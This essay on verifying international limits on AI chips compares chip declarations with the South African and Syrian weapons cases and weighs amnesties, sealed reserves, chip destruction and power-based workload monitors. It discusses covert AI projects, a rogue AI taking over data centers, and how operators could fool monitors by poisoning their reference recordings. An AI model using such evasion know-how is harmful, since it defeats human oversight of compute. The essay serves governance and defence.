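Inspectors can check that a declaration is accurate by visiting the listed sites and counting the chips, but they learn almost nothing from these visits about whether the declaration is complete. Suppose the invented state owns 2 million H100-equivalents and declares 1.7 million of them. Inspectors could count every declared chip, find no mistakes, and still miss the 300,000 undeclared ones.

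Arms inspectors faced this problem in South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. To test whether the list was complete, inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much enriched uranium it could have produced. Their first calculations did not match the declared amount. After more work on the records, and on how much uranium-235 had ended up in the plant's waste, they concluded that the two were consistent.

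South Africa cooperated unusually well and let inspectors visit places that were not on its list. Even so, it did not admit until March 1993 that it had built the bombs, and by then it had destroyed many of the program's documents. The IAEA took until 2010 to reach its broader conclusion that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Syria's declaration went much worse. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. International inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of this stock, but they found traces of nerve agents that Syria could not explain, and Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the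 inspectors' organization held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the inspectors' organization estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the program, several times as many as Syria had declared.

The South African method carries over to chips fairly well. Factory records can show how many chips a country could have received, just as enrichment records showed how much enriched uranium South Africa could have made. Chips are easier to count in one respect, because each has a serial number, while inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium. But South Africa's bomb material came from one state-owned plant, whereas a country's AI chips may have come through hundreds of dealers and be held by thousands of private owners.

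Honest mistakes become a serious problem with so many owners. If 5,000 owners file declarations and 4% get something wrong, inspectors have to resolve 200 discrepancies before they know whether any is deliberate. Chips are also small enough to move overnight, and they leave no chemical trace. Inspectors who arrived at an empty hall might find spare racks and oversized cooling equipment, but nothing as specific as the nerve-agent traces found in Syria.

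Inspectors could estimate how many clusters ordinary owners have failed to declare by comparing the register with a second list. Suppose the register lists 2,000 clusters, and inspectors compile a separate list of 500 from repair contracts. If 450 of those 500 are on the register, the register is probably about 90% complete, and about 220 clusters are missing from it. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if clusters missing from the register are as likely as the others to have repair contracts. A covert project would avoid both lists, so the method would underestimate what a state was hiding.

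### Giving owners a reason to come forward

A commercial owner will compare what a chip is worth hidden with what it is worth declared. Suppose a hidden H100 is worth $50,000, the price in the smuggling deal that CNAS described, and the government offers to buy it for $31,000, roughly its normal price in 2025. If the owner has a 30% chance of losing the chip to inspectors, hiding it is worth $35,000 on average, before any fine. A fine of more than about $13,000 a chip would make selling to the government the better choice. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $140,000.

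Most owners would probably prefer to keep using their chips for permitted work, and allowing this would cost governments much less than buying the chips. Buying the entire 2025 stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at $31,000 each would cost over $600 billion. Scher and colleagues expect buybacks and paid storage to be most useful for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, whose owners may decide that monitoring isn't worth the trouble. They also propose that governments buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use at a secret site. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

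A government that bought back chips without good sales records would not know what share of them it had collected. New Zealand had this problem with guns in 2019, when it banned most semi-automatic weapons and paid owners to hand them in. It collected about 56,000 guns, but it had no register of them, and an official estimate of how many existed ran from about 55,000 to 240,000. The buyback may have collected nearly all of the banned guns or less than a quarter of them.

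Owners of smuggled chips need an amnesty as well as a payment. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the number has probably grown since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents at about 1 kW each. Since the trade is legal inside China, the main risk to owners is American penalties against them and their suppliers. The United States would therefore have to promise not to use the register for export-control cases, which Congress might find very hard to accept after the hearings of late 2026.

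An amnesty works best before the search starts. Owners don't yet know how good the search will be, and inspectors don't have to look for any cluster that is declared. Owners can also name their suppliers, which may lead inspectors to other buyers. If the amnesty comes later, many who accept it will be owners whom inspectors were about to catch anyway, and the government will have waived their penalties for little in return.

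The threat of a search still has to be credible. In 2009 the United States offered reduced penalties to taxpayers with secret foreign accounts while it was forcing the Swiss bank UBS to hand over customers' names. About 15,000 people came forward that year. Many of them would presumably have stayed quiet if UBS had not been about to hand over names.

Generous terms can also reward hoarding. If dealers expect a government to pay $50,000 for a smuggled chip, they will smuggle in more before the deadline. Even an amnesty that pays nothing encourages hoarding if people expect another one later. Governments can limit both effects by paying less than the market price, excluding chips bought after the announcement, and making the terms worse over time. The American tax program made its terms worse by raising its main penalty from 20% of the hidden account in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012.

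Rewards for informants should start when the amnesty ends. During the amnesty, owners would then know that any employee could soon profit from reporting them. If the reward were 10% of the value of the chips, a technician who exposed 10,000 H100s would receive about $31 million. A reward that large would also attract false reports, so inspectors should pay only after they find the chips. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as more useful for checking on foreign governments than for finding private clusters at home. An informant against a foreign government may need safe passage out of the country more than money.

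Cash and amnesties would do little to persuade the hypothetical state to declare its chips, because it wants them for what they can train. A change of policy might persuade it, as happened in South Africa, and the treaty should make it easy for a new government to correct an old declaration. A grace period of perhaps a year, during which states could add chips without penalty, would allow this. The period should have a fixed end. Otherwise, a state could keep revising its declaration as inspectors uncovered more, as Syria did.

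### Reporting at home first

Governments can start collecting declarations from their own companies long before a treaty exists. Until January 2025, President Biden's executive order on AI required American companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold was about 6,000 times higher than the draft treaty's, so it covered only sites large enough for satellites to find anyway.

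Newer rules do little to get existing chips declared. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to provide an inventory of their chips. Astral Codex Ten describes federal rules from the same month, part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, that require chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers and show that those customers check their own. These checks happen at the point of sale, so they add little information about chips that companies already own. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight.

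*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes the most ambitious reporting proposal so far. Each AI company would log every hour of work by every chip it uses, along with who ran the job and the type of chip. The company would sort this work into categories, such as serving customers and research that makes models more capable, and estimate how much of its compute stood idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen would first add the disclosure to the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then move it to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports.

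They think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That figure depends on additional auditing measures, because they say the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. One safeguard is to publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, chosen at random and weighted by compute. If the company had mislabeled 6% of that compute, the sample would include at least one mislabeled project 84% of the time, but a reader would still have to recognize the mislabeling from the description.

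An error of 6% is tolerable when judging how a company divides its compute, but it is large compared with a hidden stock of chips. At a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly Google's holdings, a 6% error would be 300,000, as many as the invented state hides. The logs also cover only the chips the company chooses to connect to the logging system. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside compute among the attacks that worry them most.

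Auditors could partly close this gap by comparing the logs with purchase records. If the purchase records show 5 million chips, the logs for two weeks should add up to 1.68 billion chip-hours, including idle time. If they add up to only 1.58 billion, about 300,000 chips are missing from the logs. Auditors would need to get the purchase records from the chipmaker, because a company hiding chips would leave them out of its own records.

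Early reports would also be useful in later negotiations. In the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports on the locations and capacities of their data centers before they agree to any limit. Governments and companies have less reason to lie then, because nobody is yet restricting how they use their chips. A state that began hiding chips only when the limit approached would have to explain why its total had fallen since the previous report.

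## Deciding whether declared chips are used, sealed or destroyed

Once owners have declared their chips, governments can let the chips keep working under supervision, switch them off and lock them away, or destroy them. Owners will want to know what will happen to their chips before they declare them, so the choice also affects how complete the register is.

Under monitored use, chips stay in declared data centers and do permitted work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would preserve today's AI services, so most chips would run existing models. The first task of monitoring would be to confirm that they were not training new ones. A sealed reserve is a stock of declared chips that stay switched off under continuous checks. Destruction means breaking up the chips in front of inspectors, who then remove them from the register.

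### Comparing the three options

| | Monitored use | Sealed reserve | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per H100-equivalent | Monitoring equipment, while the owner still earns | About $5,000 a year in lost use | About $31,000 once, at the 2025 price |
| Checks needed | What every chip is doing, all the time | That every chip is present and off | One witnessed event |
| Time to return to forbidden training | Hours | Days from racks, three to six months from a warehouse | Over a year with factories running, several years without |
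| Owners' willingness to declare | Highest | Lower, unless governments pay rent | Lowest, unless governments pay in full |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Such a site holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents at 1 kW each, so a year of sealing would cost roughly $5,000 per H100-equivalent. Sealing the 2025 world stock of 20 million would therefore cost around $100 billion a year, and after about six years the losses would exceed the price of buying the chips. Closing a working site would probably cost more than opening a new one late, because existing customers would lose a service.

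Chips in monitored use can return to forbidden training almost at once because they already have power, cooling and network connections. A declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about seven hours. Chips from a warehouse would need much the same installation work as new ones, for which Epoch AI allows three to six months. Replacing 20 million destroyed H100-equivalents would take 15 months at the late-2025 production rate.

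The fine needed to make owners declare their chips depends on what happens to the chips afterward. In the earlier example, a smuggled H100 is worth $50,000 hidden and has a 30% chance of discovery. If declaring the chip lets its owner keep $31,000 of value through permitted work, a fine of about $13,000 is enough to make declaring the better choice. If the government seals the chip and the owner values it at only $10,000 sealed, the fine has to exceed $83,000, and if the government destroys it without compensation, the fine has to exceed $117,000.

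Governments also have reason to dislike destruction because a state that destroyed all its chips would have nothing to fall back on if a rival had hidden some. A rule of total destruction therefore gives every party a reason to hide a few. A sealed reserve is easier to accept because the state still has the chips if the agreement fails.

### Whether a large legal stock makes a hidden one less dangerous

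The AI Futures Project's Plan A keeps nearly all declared chips in use and lets their number grow. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explains why in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AI research depends heavily on compute, so a covert project with a tiny share of the world's chips should fall far behind the open projects. By the time it built something dangerous, the rest of the world would have had similar systems for a while and could defend itself.

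In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide. Larsen estimates that research slows about sixfold for each tenfold cut in compute. At that rate, the covert project would be about 100 times slower than a project with all the world's chips. If governments destroyed nine-tenths of the legal stock, it would be only about 18 times slower than a project with all the remaining chips.

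The opposing view is that a stock of chips able to train a dangerous system is a threat no matter how many chips others own. Scher and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters. In a year, 500,000 H100-equivalents can do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, whether they are 0.25% of the world's chips or all of them.

These views partly reflect different fears. A large legal stock of chips helps if the worry is that a cheating state will gain power over its rivals, because its relative position then matters most. Keeping the cheat behind offers much less protection if the worry is that it will lose control of its own AI, although the open projects' defenses might still help. The argument from relative position also requires the open projects to keep advancing. The draft treaty stops frontier training altogether, so using 200 million chips to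 answer customers' questions would not keep those projects ahead.

Kokotajlo's reply to people who fear small covert projects is that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years with very little compute, today's leading companies could do it much faster, perhaps in a few months. That is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but it doesn't favor a large legal stock of chips over a small one, since a supporter of a halt could accept it and conclude that the companies' chips are dangerous too. Kokotajlo also accepts that a covert project could do a great deal over decades, so the comparison with the companies becomes a weaker argument the longer the limit has to last.

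A large legal stock also makes monitoring harder. To keep forbidden work below 300,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 98.5% of a world stock of 20 million, but 99.85% of a stock of 200 million. With the larger stock, a government could match the covert project's compute by misusing 0.25% of the legal chips.

### The dry tinder objection

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries about what would happen to Plan A's legal chips if the deal collapsed. He compares the chips to flammable material that people pile up inside a city while there is a fire outside. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better successors.

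Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets the world's compute grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

Unused algorithms would pile up as well. Companies in Plan A publish their research, and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use, so anyone who left the deal would have a list of banned methods to try. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one first for fear that another would.

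The figure of less than a day is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some research needs time as well as chips. If an experiment takes a week, extra compute can't produce the result on the first day. But the objection to Plan A doesn't depend on that figure, because governments would struggle to respond even within two weeks.

How much the objection matters depends on what would have happened without the deal and on how likely the deal is to collapse. Davidson says that for someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely, a faster explosion adds little risk. For someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, the extra chips could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan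 A's own analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

Davidson's figures come from adding chips, so they do not support destroying existing ones. If the stock stayed at its 2030 level, an intelligence explosion after the deal collapsed would have no more chips than one before the deal, though it could still benefit from any algorithms discovered in the meantime.

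### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A (Larsen et al.) addresses this problem by making the added chips easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal failed, each side could destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal began, which would return both to roughly where they started.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and recommends using both. In the first, new American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either side could stop the other's chips by withholding the message. The second method relies on where the data centers are, since somebody might find a way to run the chips without the message. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If China moved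 to seize the American sites, their operators would presumably destroy the chips to stop China from using them.

The aim is to get rid of the chips without a missile attack on Virginia. Kokotajlo still calls it a very scary situation that could lead to a world war. The host countries might also refuse or later change their minds, in which case Kokotajlo would look for others. He thinks a host such as Mongolia could ask for a share of the data centers or the right to see what they were being used for.

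Davidson raises three difficulties. Detection might take days, giving a cheat time to finish the work or copy its new model to a safe place. Destruction might also take days if the cheat had disabled the locks and sent troops to defend the sites. Davidson worries most that the other side might decide not to go through with the destruction.

Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Here, the same expectation would protect a cheat by discouraging the other side from punishing it. If China destroyed American data centers after an American breach, it would expect to lose its own, along with everything in its economy that depended on them. Davidson argues that both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since a cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical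 economy.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. In Plan A, countries also keep some chips in "cold storage", a sealed reserve that is exempt from destruction and divided in proportion to what each country owned before the deal. Davidson puts the shares at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Carrying out the threat would reduce China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

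A hidden stock would also matter far more after the destruction. Suppose the cold storage held 10 million H100-equivalents in total. China's official share would be 800,000, so a covert project with 500,000 would increase China's compute by more than 60%. Before the destruction, the same project would have added a negligible amount. A state that expected the deal to fail would therefore have more reason to hide chips.

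Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but one false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy. A government that doubted its own willingness to act would probably do better to accumulate fewer chips.

### Dismantling the supply chain

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Because AI progress now depends on enormous spending on hardware, he sees this as a way to avoid choosing between two unacceptable risks.

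Dismantling would make a return to forbidden training very slow, because a country would have to rebuild factories and their suppliers before it could replace any chips. It would also simplify enforcement. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that chip factories, unlike data centers, are hard to hide. A covert project would also stop getting more chips, because smugglers would have no new or declared chips to divert. Without new chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents that lost 10% of its chips each year would shrink by almost two-thirds in ten years.

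The counterargument is that dismantling the declared chips would make those 100,000 chips much more valuable to their owner. They would go from 0.05% of the world's compute, as part of a stock of 200 million, to possibly the largest working AI cluster anywhere. No other country could catch up with what that cluster produced until it had rebuilt an industry. If negotiations over restarting research lasted a decade, the covert project would have that time to improve its algorithms.

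Dismantling the declared chips would also leave a secret AI with no large data centers to take over and few robots to command, and building them would be hard to conceal. In Plan A, by contrast, a covert AI that gained control of 1% of 200 million chips would have 2 million, four times as many as the hidden project it came from had. So dismantling gives a covert project a bigger lead but makes that lead harder to use. Dismantling looks more attractive to someone who expects a dangerous AI to need a lot of hardware to act.

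Davidson prefers a less drastic plan that would ban new chips and factories at first and let capabilities grow slowly through software. Its main drawback is that models might become harder to understand. Plan A can use extra chips to run large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient models might reason in internal codes that people can't read. Better software is also more likely than chips to leak to covert projects. Davidson would reduce leaks with stronger security and by favoring algorithms that work only on very large clusters or on the particular hardware that legal projects use. Larsen, too, suggests studying a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

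Davidson thinks governments should start this way because they could change course later. They can always build more chips, but once companies own valuable data centers, nobody will want to destroy them. This is a convincing reason not to build the chips yet. For chips that already exist, the same reasoning favors sealing them over destroying them, because a government can destroy a sealed chip later but can't restore a destroyed one.

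### Checking that sealed chips stay off

A switched-off chip is much easier to check than a running one, because inspectors don't have to work out what it is doing. A sealed hall should use only enough electricity for lights, cameras and alarms. Secretly running 1,000 H100s there would draw about 1 MW, which an ordinary meter on the building's supply would show immediately.

The meter is useful only if it covers every source of power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. It found that officials could not lawfully do so fast enough, and that backup power had kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Inspectors should therefore remove a hall's generators and batteries before sealing it, and preferably also the cables connecting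 the racks to the supply.

Someone could also swap the chips for broken ones and run the working ones elsewhere. Numbered seals and cameras make this harder, and inspectors can open a random sample of racks and briefly power up the chips to check their identities. If 3% of a reserve of 10 million chips had been swapped, or 300,000 chips, a random check of 100 would find at least one replacement with 95% probability. If only 0.1% had been swapped, or 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same probability.

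### Checking chips in use

Monitoring declared chips in use requires a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chip. One approach is to have a classifier learn to recognize training from labeled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) attached a current probe to one GPU's power supply and recorded 1,610 traces, including 680 in which the operator disguised the work. The classifier identified training with 97% accuracy, even on model families it had not learned from. Its detection rate fell to 48–88% against one unfamiliar disguise, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98%.

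Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach of recording what permitted work looks like and treating everything else as suspicious. Inspectors then don't have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. A program learned the patterns of the permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle). It scored each five-second stretch of new recording by how unusual it looked, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches crossed a threshold.

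Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, such as running it alongside permitted work or changing the timing of its steps. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained hidden training. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, Kimpson inserted bursts of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes into permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

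It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a working system would need a second check before anyone sent an inspector. The true rate is uncertain, since the 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of generating text.

The more serious weakness is that the program compares everything against recordings of permitted work, which have to come from the operator's own chips. A dishonest operator could run some training while inspectors were recording. Kimpson used one set of recordings to learn the normal patterns and another to set the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings in the second set raised the threshold enough to hide the best-disguised training run completely. Permitted work set off no extra alarms, so the monitor would have seemed to work normally.

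An honest mistake could have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but kept it in the second, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and stayed quiet on permitted work. When both sets lacked idle time, the failure was obvious because the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle.

Inspectors can test for a silent failure by running some training themselves and checking whether the alarm goes off. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's undisguised training, while the one with the mistaken reference flagged only 0.17%. This test would have missed the 90 seconds of added training, because the monitor in that case still caught undisguised training. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with well-disguised training, watching the operator during the reference recordings, and spreading those recordings over several sessions. In one check, a monitor using a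 reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the disguises were not tailored to defeat this monitor, as a state laboratory's would be. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a maintenance job the operator forgot to declare. Operators would have to declare every kind of work they do, and nobody has measured how much effort that would take at a data center with thousands of customers.

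One power meter for the whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modeled such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The researchers conclude that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm and that hiding it would be expensive. The result comes from simulation and applies to training in which the chips keep in step.

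The hypothetical state could pass all these tests at its declared sites and still have its 300,000 undeclared H100-equivalents.

### Who should hold a reserve

If each country kept its reserve of sealed chips at home, it could break the seals and run the chips within days. Storing the chips in a third country would slow this down, but the host would gain a lot of influence and might become a target. Governments could also split the equipment, with the chips in one country and the network switches and power supplies in another. Anyone who seized one half could not start training until they had replaced the other, which would take time.

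Somebody must also decide when to open the reserve. The draft treaty would give authority to an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* also describes a technical body that would update thresholds and standards. Plan A is less clear. A critic complains that the AI Futures Project's proposal has "no actual decision procedures", even though it goes into detail about making compute visible.

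Releasing sealed chips is easiest to justify when they replace chips that fail in permitted use. If governments closed the factories, kept 10 million H100-equivalents running and sealed another 10 million, a 10% yearly failure rate would use up 1 million sealed chips a year. The reserve could therefore keep existing services going for ten years. The technical body could approve these replacements routinely, as long as inspectors destroyed a failed chip for each one they released.

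Releasing chips for new frontier training should be much harder. Both governments would need to agree that the research had become safe, and they could open the reserve in stages so that inspectors had time to check each stage. The sealed chips might still be useful by then. According to IFP, a think tank, past generations of AI chips were used for frontier training for about four years, but newer chips were replacing them throughout that time. If nobody made new chips, the sealed ones would stay competitive for longer.

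The hardest case is the discovery of a covert project. Someone who takes the relative view might want to release enough chips to overtake it. The absolute view would treat that as a second race to build the same dangerous system, and would allow chips to be released only for defensive work such as finding software vulnerabilities. A cheating government could veto the response to its own cheating if both council members had to agree, but if the accused government lost its vote, the other could gain control of the reserve through a false accusation. A partial solution is to agree in advance on a fixed amount for defensive work, which an outside panel could release after confirming the evidence.

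Owners would press for the chips' release long before any of this happened. At the 2025 price, a reserve of 10 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $310 billion. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its chips. Governments could reduce the pressure by buying the reserve, so that no company would profit from opening it.
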